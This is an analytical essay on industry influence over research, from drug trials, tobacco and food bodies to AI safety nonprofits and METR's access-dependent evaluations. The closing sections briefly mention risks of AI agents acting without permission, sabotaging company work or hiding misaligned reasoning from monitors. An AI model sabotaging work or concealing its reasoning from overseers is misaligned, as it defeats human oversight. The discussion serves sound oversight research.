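Ahn and colleagues cite a survey of 3,247 scientists in which 15.5 per cent admitted changing a study's design, methods or results because of pressure from a funding source. That source was not necessarily a company. A sponsor can also benefit from ordinary decisions that would not be considered misconduct.

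One such decision is what to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes work by Fabbri and colleagues on research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 per cent of the projects examined lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and 10 per cent examined highly processed food. Even if every project were sound, the public would hear more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

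The choice of comparator, the treatment researchers test a new one against, can also decide the result. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show that the drug works, but not that it works better than a competitor's. An AI company could likewise compare a model that has a new safeguard with one that has none, which would make almost any safeguard look good.

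In trials of biologic drugs, the gap between industry-funded and other trials was 18 percentage points overall, 14 among trials against an active treatment, and nine among trials against a placebo or nothing. The gap would be expected to shrink within these subgroups if the choice of comparator explained part of the difference. But neither of the smaller gaps was statistically significant, and only 37 of the trials had no industry funding, so the subgroups were too small to show much.

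Researchers must also choose which outcome to measure. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) found higher odds of a favourable outcome in trials with for-profit funding, and traced the difference mainly to surrogate endpoints, which stand in for what patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogate endpoints are cheaper and faster to measure, so a company has good reasons to use them even if it isn't trying to make its drug look better. In Holman and Bruner's example, the surrogate endpoint was the suppression of irregular heartbeats.

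Selective publication can create a large bias even when every study is accurate. If a company runs ten trials, five of which favour its drug, and never publishes three of the unfavourable ones, readers will find five favourable trials out of seven, or 71 per cent. Companies can also increase the number of favourable publications. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles on passive smoking from published conference proceedings with 100 from journals. Among the conference articles, 46 per cent supported the tobacco industry's position, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles. None of the conference proceedings was peer reviewed, and the industry had sponsored six of the 11 conferences.

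Findings can shift as late as the wording of the conclusions. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83). *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* uses tobacco industry documents to show how Philip Morris, which had funded the review, got its author to soften his conclusion about second-hand smoke. He kept the formal right to approve his own text throughout, but it gave him little protection.

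### Whether the ties cause the difference

Companies may pay for studies they expect to go well. A drug company knows its own products and has little reason to spend money on a trial it expects to fail. Favourable results would then be accurate, and the only bias would be in the company's choice of what to test. Lesser and colleagues list this among the possible explanations for their findings.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this explanation by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. If a drug is really better than its rival, it should win by about the same margin whoever funds the trial. ScienceBlog describes one of her examples, in which the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

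Three trials are very few, but across all of Oostrom's data, a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Differences in dosage, trial length, trial size and patient characteristics explained little of this, but selective publication was important. Oostrom suggests that preregistering trials may help. Her study is better evidence of cause than the simple comparisons, at least for company funding of psychiatric drug trials.

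The case that personal ties cause favourable findings is weaker. A company may choose to consult experts who already think well of its drug, and their opinion would then explain both the consulting fee and the favourable trial. Ahn and colleagues say that their design, which looks at published trials at a single point in time, can't establish cause. Any comparison of nonprofit boards would have a similar problem, because a nonprofit with moderate views about AI companies is probably more likely to invite their employees, and those employees are probably more likely to accept.

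Defenders of industry research also point out, with good evidence, that its quality is often no worse. Cochrane found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Industry-sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). Five reports in the nutrition review compared quality, and none found a link with sponsorship.

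Some researchers switch a trial's main outcome after registering it, which lets them emphasise whichever measurement came out best. Evidence is mixed on whether this is more common in industry-funded trials. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* found it less often in cancer trials with for-profit funding, with an odds ratio of 0.27 (0.11 to 0.62). *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found significant changes more often in diabetes trials with industry funding, with an odds ratio of 1.76 (1.31 to 2.36).

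Research can be technically sound and still be biased towards its sponsor. Quality checklists cover how carefully researchers answered their question, but a sponsor can get a favourable answer by choosing the question. Cochrane concluded that the standard checks could not explain the bias it found. If an outside review found no problems with an AI safety nonprofit's methods, that would be reassuring about each report, but readers would learn little about which reports the nonprofit had decided not to commission.

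A broader objection is that every researcher has some bias, whether from a favourite theory, a career or a political view. Lesser and colleagues reply that these biases tend to cancel out across a large field, because one scientist can build a reputation by disproving another's theory, while industry money pushes in the same direction every time. This reply is persuasive for nutrition, which has thousands of researchers with different interests, but less so for AI safety, where a few philanthropic funders support much of the work and their opinions may not cancel out either.

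### The missing evidence on board seats

Research on technology companies is closer in subject, but it has mostly measured how common ties are. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 28 per cent had at least one author with an industry affiliation, as did more than a third of those from 2024. The study did not test whether those papers reached different conclusions.

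*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties did not appear in the papers. Research with ties was also less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. Critics of company directors would predict this pattern, with industry ties influencing the choice of topic, but it could also arise because scientists who enjoy working with companies are interested in different questions.

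None of these studies measured board seats. A director's industry tie probably affects a single report less than its lead author's tie would, because directors normally have less say over the report. But a director's tie could affect more projects, through the budget and the choice of chief executive. The medical studies would miss such an effect because they begin with published papers.

"Favourable" is also harder to define in AI safety than in drug trials, where a drug either beats its comparator or doesn't. A report that a model has dangerous abilities might embarrass its developer or advertise how powerful the model is. Researchers would have to decide which findings help which company before they could calculate any ratio.

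There is also little evidence on whether company ties help researchers ask better questions or get their findings used, as supporters expect. The studies mostly measure whether results favoured a company.

A study could test the effect of board seats more directly by tracking what a nonprofit investigated and said about a company before and after one of the company's employees became a director, and comparing it with similar nonprofits that appointed someone else. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest the same before-and-after comparison for researchers who join a company. Wang and Elfenbein used this method to study business executives and charities' income, with thousands of charities to draw on. AI safety has perhaps a few dozen suitable organisations, so the answer would be imprecise. For now the nearest evidence comes from research bodies that the tobacco and food industries set up, some of which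 had company executives on their boards.

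## What happened when industry people governed research bodies and patient groups

Cigarette, sugar and food companies set up research bodies that they funded and helped govern. The best documented of these, the Council for Tobacco Research, helped its founders mislead the public for decades. But it depended on the companies for both money and directors, so the effect of board seats can't be separated from the effect of funding. Patient groups are a closer parallel for AI safety nonprofits because most began outside industry. Many patient groups have company executives on their boards, but nobody appears to have tested whether those groups behave differently from the rest.

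### The Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and the next month they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in hundreds of newspapers. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

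The companies' representatives governed the council and controlled its budget. Its first full-time chairman, Timothy Hartnett, had recently retired as president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. University scientists sat on a separate Scientific Advisory Board, which judged grant applications. The scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan, who thought heredity explained much of cancer. Because he already believed this, the companies didn't have to persuade him, just as the sponsors in Holman and Bruner's model don't have to corrupt anyone.

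The advisers had real freedom over individual grants. Over four decades the council gave out roughly $300 million, much of it for respectable research on the biology of cancer and heart disease. In a survey published in 1991, most of the council-funded scientists who replied said that smoking causes lung cancer. But few of the grants tested what smoking does to people, and the companies could cite the spending as a sign that the question was still open.

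A second stream of money, called "special projects", bypassed the advisers. From the mid-1960s, lawyers for the companies proposed studies and researchers, and the companies' chief lawyers approved them. One aim was to find scientists who would testify for the industry in court or before Congress. The money still came through the council, so recipients could name a research body as their funder.

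Scientists with unwelcome results could come under pressure. Freddy Homburger found cancer in the throats of hamsters that had breathed smoke. He said that council representatives, one of them a lawyer, pressed him in the 1970s to avoid the word "cancer" in his paper, and that his funding then stopped.

The US government sued the companies and the council in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly to fight organised crime. The companies argued in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met that law's requirements. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them. She found that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" about the dangers of smoking, and that the council had been part of the scheme. An appeals court upheld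 most of the ruling in 2009, but dismissed the council from the case because the companies had already dissolved it, so it could not break the law again.

The directors seldom needed to overrule the scientific advisers, because the lawyers could arrange studies without the advisers' review. An independent scientific panel protects only the decisions it reviews, so an AI safety nonprofit with such a panel would have the same weakness if its board or chief executive could commission research separately.

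### The International Life Sciences Institute

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) has both academics and company people on its boards, so it resembles some AI nonprofits more than the tobacco council does. Alex Malaspina, a Coca-Cola executive, founded it in 1978 and was its president until 2001. It consists of 18 linked bodies that fund research and meetings on nutrition and food safety. *Pushing partnerships* (Steele, Ruskin and Stuckler, 2020) reports that industry gave it an initial endowment of $22 million, and that members supplied $11.6 million of its $17.7 million income in 2015.

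ILSI describes its model as a partnership between industry, universities and government. *The architecture of the state was transformed*, a study of food industry politics in Colombia, found two professors on the board of ILSI's northern Andean branch alongside employees of Nestlé and the food company Alpina. Another professor, Alan Boobis, chaired ILSI's main board of trustees while chairing a United Nations panel on the weedkiller glyphosate. Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, had given ILSI $500,000 in 2012.

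Much of the evidence about ILSI comes from emails that US Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained from public universities through freedom of information requests. In one exchange, Bruce Chassy, a retired food scientist at the University of Illinois, told a Monsanto scientist that academics should be the authors of an ILSI article because it "needs to be distanced from industry". He added that others should still be free to contribute useful parts. The Monsanto scientist, a former chair of ILSI's biotechnology committee, described a plan for future projects:

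1. People from industry, universities and government would meet at the start.
2. Academic and government scientists would do the work on their own.
3. They would bring it back to the whole group for "a final reality check".

Under this plan, industry would have a say in choosing the research question and again before publication, but all the listed authors would be outsiders.

ILSI's North American branch also paid for a review that found no reliable evidence linking any official sugar limit to health effects. The published funding statement at first named ILSI but not its industry backers. A later correction disclosed that one of the branch's technical committees had paid for the project and that ILSI had approved the scope of the protocol. The authors said they had done the study independently. Mars, the chocolate maker, criticised the paper and left ILSI in 2018, saying it did not want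 to take part in "advocacy-led studies".

The most direct evidence of discipline concerns ILSI's Mexican branch. *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) quotes an email in which Malaspina wrote that ILSI was suspending the branch. The branch had sponsored a conference on sweeteners where people discussed taxes on soft drinks. ILSI said the branch had broken its rule against lobbying. ILSI may have counted the discussion of taxes as lobbying, but it would then matter whether it was as strict about lobbying that helped its members.

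These emails are a skewed sample because US Right to Know asked for the correspondence of people with known industry ties. One of its staff also co-wrote both papers. Many of the most striking messages came from Malaspina, who had stopped running ILSI more than a decade earlier, so they are better evidence of what he thought ILSI was for than of what its trustees decided.

The draft minutes of a 2015 trustees' meeting are more reliable on that point. They record that ILSI had spent Coca-Cola's contributions on the activities the company requested. They also record that ILSI might end all its work with the World Health Organization (WHO) if the WHO insisted on calling it a private sector body. *WHO/ILSI Affiliation Sustained* (Lougheed, 2006) reports that the WHO kept official relations with ILSI in 2006 over an environmental group's objections. An ILSI email dates the end of those relations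 to January 2015, though other accounts give 2017.

Defenders of industry research can point to saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused bladder tumours in rats. Malaspina said two people connected with ILSI planned the studies that cleared it. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. An industry-backed research body can therefore be right, and may have the money and motivation to settle a question that others have dropped. In this case, though, the accurate answer also helped ILSI's members.

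The professors on ILSI's boards did not prevent the problems the emails describe, and their presence may have made ILSI's work look more independent than it was. In Selznick's terms, an industry body can also co-opt academics, who gain a visible role and lend the body their reputation.

### The Sugar Research Foundation's review

Historians disagree about another case from nutrition. In 2016, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz published an analysis of letters from the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body for American sugar companies. In 1965 the foundation had paid Harvard nutrition researchers $6,500, or about $49,000 in 2016 money, to review the evidence on diet and heart disease.

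The letters show that the foundation's research director, John Hickson, set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and read drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the sugar industry's funding. The review played down the evidence against sugar and concluded that people should eat less saturated fat and cholesterol to prevent heart disease.

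David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, two historians of public health, replied in *Science* in 2018 that the letters did not reveal a conspiracy. Companies often paid for nutrition research in the 1960s, and journals did not yet expect authors to disclose it. The Harvard researchers and many of their colleagues already thought saturated fat was the main dietary cause of heart disease. The researchers had also taken money from the dairy industry, yet their conclusions counted against dairy products. Johns and Oppenheimer thought later writers were interpreting a different industry through the history of tobacco.

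The main question is whether the researchers would have written the same review without the money. Kearns and her colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that the foundation wrote or changed the text, so the case that it altered the conclusions is circumstantial. The rebuttal is persuasive that the researchers were sincere, but it doesn't clear the foundation, which seems to have chosen sincere people who were likely to say what it wanted. Without the commission, those researchers might not have written a review of sugar at that time.

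This case is also weak evidence about the effects of board seats, because the foundation influenced the review by commissioning it and did not need a vote on a Harvard board.

### Company executives on the boards of patient groups

Patient groups campaign for people with a particular disease, inform the public and often pay for research. Like drug companies, they want good treatments to reach patients, but their interests diverge over high prices and drugs that barely work.

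*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax returns, annual reports and websites of 104 American patient groups with revenues of at least $7.5 million a year. Eighty-six of the groups (83 per cent) took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Of the 104 groups, 37 had a current executive from one of those industries on the board and four more had a former one, a total of 39 per cent. At 12 groups, a current executive was chair or vice-chair or held a similar post.

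The true share of groups with an executive on the board is probably higher, since about a quarter of the groups gave no information about their directors' jobs. If all 41 groups with an executive were among the 77 that gave this information, the share among those 77 was 53 per cent.

A later study by Bhat, Ross and Ramachandran (Yale researchers, according to Mad in America) covered the 50 patient groups with the highest revenues. ClearHealthCosts (2023) reports that 37 of them (74 per cent) had board members with past or present industry ties, and 11 had a chief executive with such ties. The newer study used a wider definition and looked at larger groups, so it doesn't show that company directors became more common after 2016.

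McCoy and colleagues did not study what the groups said or did. Even if they had, they could hardly have separated the effect of industry board seats from the effect of industry funding. Eighteen groups reported no industry funding, but 13 of those published no information about donors. The other five listed their donors, none of them from industry, but five groups are far too few for a comparison.

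Another survey asked leaders of patient groups directly whether they felt pressure to bring their group into line with corporate donors. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* reports that Rose and colleagues (2017) contacted a random sample of 439 leaders, of whom 289 replied. Their groups were much smaller, with median revenue of nearly $300,000 a year, and 67 per cent took industry money. Only 22 leaders, or 8 per cent, said they felt such pressure. Even if all 22 led industry-funded groups, they would be only about 13 per cent of the leaders of those groups.

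This is somewhat reassuring about open pressure, but leaders may not want to admit to it, and someone who has come to share a donor's views has no reason to feel pressured. The survey also asked about donors, not directors.

According to The Intercept's *New Report Exposes Patient Advocacy Groups as a Big Pharma Scam* (2016), the National Health Council, an American coalition of patient groups, argued for faster drug approvals while its board included leaders of the two main drug industry trade groups. Those directors might have influenced the council's position. But people with serious illnesses have their own reasons to want new drugs sooner, so the council might have argued for the same thing without industry leaders on its board.

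### Positions on opioids, drug prices and screening

Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, reviewed 26 studies and found only four that linked industry money to what patient groups said. They had also planned to compare the boards of groups with and without industry money, but nobody had collected the data.

| Issue | Groups with industry money | Groups without | Main weakness |
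|---|---|---|---|
| US guideline meant to reduce harm from opioids | 4 of 9 supported it | 15 of 17 supported it | One policy and 26 groups |
| European proposal on drug companies' information for patients | 6 of 6 wanted a larger role for industry | 0 of 5 did | Little difference on two related questions |
| US plan to cut spending on drugs under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people | 110 of the 147 opponents had it | 37 of the 147 opponents | No figures for supporters |
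| Harms of breast cancer screening | Websites covered 3.7 of 17 points on average | Websites covered 10 of 17 | Only 16 groups, and the gap could be chance |

The opioid study has the most useful comparison. If funding were unrelated to a group's position, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But the result is fragile, because one more supporter among the nine funded groups would raise that figure to about 14 per cent. Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform* reports that two of the study's authors had publicly backed the guideline, so they had a stake in the debate too.

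In the European study, all six funded groups supported a larger role for industry, and none of the five unfunded groups did. But only one funded group and one unfunded group supported broadcast advertising of drugs. Funding was therefore associated with agreement with industry on one question but not on a closely related one, which would be odd if the funders simply dictated positions.

A newer count from the campaign group Public Citizen has the same weakness as the Medicare study. Knievel and Claypool, in *Patient Groups, Big Pharma and Medicare Price Negotiation*, looked at 74 organisations that signed a letter supporting a bill to delay price negotiations for some drugs. At least 54 of them (73 per cent) had financial or partnership links with drug companies. But in the two surveys of patient groups, 67 and 83 per cent took industry money, so the organisations that signed may have been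 no more likely to have such links than those that did not.

Fabbri and colleagues rated the evidence on policy positions as very low quality and warned that companies may choose to fund groups that already agree with them. On balance, the studies suggest that patient groups with industry money tend to side with their funders on some disputed issues. None of the studies estimates the additional effect of having an industry director on the board.

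### Leaders of medical associations

The leaders of medical associations are mostly practising doctors who receive money from companies, whereas an industry executive on a patient group's board works for one. Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues (2020), in *Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry*, looked up 328 leaders of ten American associations in a public database of company payments. They found payments to 235 of them (72 per cent), worth almost $130 million over about six years.

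About 80 per cent of that total was research money, mostly paid to the institutions where the leaders worked. Payments for consulting, speaking, meals and similar items came to $24.8 million. The median for leaders who received any payments ranged from $212 at the American Psychiatric Association to about $518,000 at the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Counting leaders with ties would give a few meals the same weight as a large drug trial.

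Moynihan and colleagues argue that board members set the tone for an association's work, including its guidelines, even though they rarely write the guidelines. The researchers found explicit warnings about unnecessary diagnosis or treatment in six of the 28 guidelines they checked, and implicit ones in four more. But they did not test whether associations whose leaders received more money gave fewer warnings, so the link between payments and guidelines is plausible but unproven.

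The figures are relevant to the argument that expert fields are too small to supply directors without industry ties. At the Infectious Diseases Society of America, 93 per cent of leaders had received industry payments, compared with 37 per cent at the American Psychiatric Association. Psychiatrists prescribe plenty of drugs, so working with an industry's products doesn't make ties to that industry unavoidable. But these associations can choose leaders from thousands of members, which few AI safety nonprofits could match.

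Board members of industry-funded groups can also bring those ties into government advisory roles. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. Each committee usually includes a patient representative and a consumer representative. At 38 per cent of meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that took drug company money. At 11 per cent, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. Many of these representatives were directors, founders or chief executives of their groups, and the connection was often not disclosed at the meetings.

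Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes or advice. A similar chain of ties could form in AI policy if a government invited the head of an AI safety nonprofit to speak as an independent expert without asking which companies' employees sit on the nonprofit's board.

### When a body goes against an industry it has ties to

The American Diabetes Association received $26.4 million from drug companies between 2010 and 2022, according to KFF Health News' *Millions of Dollars Flow From Pharma to Patient Advocacy Groups*. It nevertheless supported letting Medicare negotiate drug prices, which several drug companies sued to stop. The American Heart Association, which received $64.1 million, took no public position on negotiation. The American Cancer Society and its campaigning arm received $23.1 million. The campaigning arm also took no public position, saying the effect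 on patients' access to cancer treatment was unclear.

All three organisations said that donations did not influence their positions. The diabetes association's stance shows that large gifts don't always prevent opposition. The silence of the other two is harder to interpret, because a group can stay out of a dispute for many reasons, but critics of company directors do predict this kind of silence. These examples are about donations, however, and don't show whether any of the three had drug executives on its board at the time.

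The two Future of Life Institute directors with ties to AI companies, Victoria Krakovna (Google DeepMind) and Jaan Tallinn (Anthropic), both signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

They had helped to found the institute in 2014, before Krakovna joined DeepMind and before Anthropic existed. No company sent them to the board, and they had reasons to care about the institute apart from their later ties. A director nominated by a company might behave differently. The tobacco council's directors, for example, were there to represent their employers.

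### How closely the parallels fit AI safety

The table compares each kind of body with its nearest equivalent in AI.

| Body | Origin | Company people in its governance | Company money | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette companies, to defend their product | They controlled the board | Virtually all of its income | An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum |
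| International Life Sciences Institute | A Coca-Cola executive | They share boards with academics | About two-thirds of income in 2015 came from members | Partnership on AI |
| Large patient groups | Mostly people concerned about a disease | At least 36 per cent have a current executive on the board | At least 83 per cent take some | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Medical associations | Doctors | Most leaders receive company payments | Varies | Nonprofits whose leaders advise AI companies |

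These similarities are in structure, not conduct. The Frontier Model Forum is open about being an industry body, while the tobacco companies presented their council to the public as a body seeking the truth.

The tobacco council is the worst comparison for most AI safety nonprofits because its founders wanted to protect cigarettes from the evidence. Many AI safety nonprofits have founders who were worried about AI and would regard a falsely reassuring result as a disaster. Cigarette executives also denied for decades that smoking had been shown to cause cancer, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. A company director on an AI safety board may sincerely want the nonprofit to find dangers.

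Founders' good motives offer limited protection. People who cared about a disease founded many of the patient groups in McCoy and colleagues' study, and drug executives still joined their boards. A sincere founder may invite company people for good reasons and leave later directors to deal with the consequences. A nonprofit's purpose makes deliberate deception unlikely, but it does much less to prevent the slow drift that critics describe.

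Patient groups are therefore the best guide of the four, partly because their interests overlap with drug companies' interests much as AI safety nonprofits' interests overlap with AI companies'. A drug company and a patient group can agree on nearly everything except price. An AI company and a safety nonprofit might agree on research into hidden reasoning in AI models but disagree about legal liability or a law that delays releases. Any effect of board seats should be easiest to find on the subjects where the two disagree.

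In medicine, industry funding and board seats usually come together, but in AI safety they are sometimes separate. The Cooperative AI Foundation has company directors but no known company funding, while METR gets free use of companies' models but has no known company directors. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution partly with carmakers' money, also keeps its sponsors off its board. Comparing organizations that have only company directors with those that have only company support could help researchers separate the effects of the two, though there are too few such organizations for a precise answer.

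Nobody has produced internal documents showing that a company used a seat on an AI safety board to change research. This is some evidence that it hasn't happened, but it would be stronger evidence if outsiders had been able to examine the records. The tobacco documents became public through lawsuits, mostly in the 1990s, some forty years after the council began. The ILSI emails became public because some of the writers worked at public universities and were subject to freedom of information laws. Those laws generally do not cover correspondence between a private AI company and a private nonprofit.

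## What AI companies' control of access does to outside safety research

AI companies hold most of the evidence outsiders need to check their safety claims. Anyone can test a model after its release, but only the developer can show researchers an unreleased model or records of its internal incidents. The evaluator METR has gained much deeper access since 2023 with no company employee known to be on its board. In return, it has accepted limits on what it publishes, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies has affected some of its judgements.

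### How companies control the evidence about themselves

Technology companies hold the data that scientists need to study their products and supply much of the money for the research. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that this gives companies unusual influence over the evidence for regulating them. Researchers who want to know what a social media platform shows its users often need the platform's own records, whereas epidemiologists could count lung cancers among smokers without help from cigarette makers.

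A company can limit what outside researchers find by choosing which records to share. In October 2025, four outside laboratories were due to receive data on teenagers who use Meta's platform, but they could not ask which posts the teenagers had seen. They therefore could not have discovered, as Meta's own researchers had, that material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers.

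A company can also influence a study's design. In a project on the 2020 US election, academic researchers needed Meta's approval for every experiment they proposed. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to fitting air filters in factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. The research team did not disclose these measures when it published.

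In the same project, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6 per cent lower among people who left the platform, with a p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect) of 0.015. The researchers then corrected for the many outcomes they had tested, which raised the p-value to 0.076. This was above the usual limit of 0.05, so they did not count the result as significant. Meta had used a limit of 0.1 in an earlier study of benefits to well-being, which the election result would have met. The correction was good statistical practice, so any bias would lie in the use of a looser limit for results that favoured the company.

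Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these examples to make a case, so the examples don't show how often companies behave this way. Most come from social media, where outsiders could rarely query a platform's ranking system directly. Released AI models are easier to study because anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to them, but unreleased models are at least as hard for outsiders to study as those ranking systems were. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories, and that universities increasingly struggle to examine, reproduce or contest the systems those laboratories build.

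Despite both problems, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not recommend separating industry and academia completely. They accept that collaboration can give researchers data they could not otherwise get and can help get findings used in products, two of the benefits that supporters of company directors describe.

### Which safety questions need a company's help

Plenty of safety research needs no special access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks three "No company involvement". All three covered models that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download. The other 12 were partnerships covering models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

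Research on how AI affects people faces more ordinary obstacles. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies with human participants and found that the main barriers were time, funding and finding participants. Either a company or a research grant could help with all three.

Outside researchers need access to study what happens inside a company. They might want to know whether training has taught a model to hide its reasoning, or whether the company's monitoring would catch an agent that misbehaved. To find out, they need details of the training, records of past incidents and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Public products often show only a summary of that text.

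More access seems to improve evaluations. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that greater access had allowed a "more meaningful evaluation" of OpenAI's GPT-5 than of past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. But evaluators still take some company statements on trust. For its November 2025 evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model or directly pressured it to hide misaligned reasoning. An outside evaluator in that position can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its premises, but not whether all the premises are correct.

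### METR's 2026 pilot with four companies

METR has described in unusual detail what it gained and gave up in one exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, examined the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might act without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the work had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
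2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report about the industry and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR therefore had more independence than under some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit its reports for approval.

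A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company started besides the four that finished. A company that expected an embarrassing report could easily avoid one by leaving, so those that stayed may have had less to fear. But without that option, some of the four might have refused to join, and the public would have learned even less.

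Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It says it did not flag companies' removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims. The report's opening statement says that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where explicitly noted. Readers have to trust METR on this, because they can't see what was removed.

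METR also says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design, such as the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

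Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is good editing, but it becomes a source of bias if an evaluator does it only when the claim is unflattering. METR does not say whether it treated flattering claims the same way. Readers probably lost more because METR avoided comparing companies. Lawmakers and customers would like to know which company is most careful, and a public ranking would give the others a reason to improve. But the companies may not have supplied comparable information, so a ranking could have been unfair, and a company that expected to come last might not have taken part.

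METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It is not a neutral judge of its own work, but it volunteered details that critics would use against it, which makes its account more credible than a simple claim of independence. The account shows that dependence on AI companies for access affected the process, but no public evidence shows that it changed the conclusions.

A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably right, and resource dependence theory would predict it. The companies also benefit, because a favourable review is worth more from a respected outsider. But they can choose among reviewers or do without one, while METR can get access to an unreleased Anthropic model only from Anthropic.

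### How the terms have changed since 2023

METR had far less access in its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes them as informal pilots or research collaborations and says they should not be considered audits. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. It did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for particular tasks.

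Anthropic offered much more access in 2025, when it asked METR to review a report Anthropic had written on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the report with and without redactions, read internal material and interviewed key employees. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. METR thought that, on balance, they were, and it got Anthropic to add some information about a redacted passage. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions.

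An earlier draft of that review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. METR explains that Anthropic had addressed many of its objections before publication. Outsiders who compared only the totals might suspect that METR had gone easy on Anthropic, but the list should also shrink if a review leads the company to fix problems. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for a review that METR (2026) published in March.

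OpenAI kept tighter control, requiring its communications and legal teams to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol. The second approval came a month after the four-company report, so METR did not have the same freedom in its next evaluation. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. METR still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Lucas Sato of METR gave a similar account of the GPT-5 report in 2025, when the redactions covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background to an interim report.

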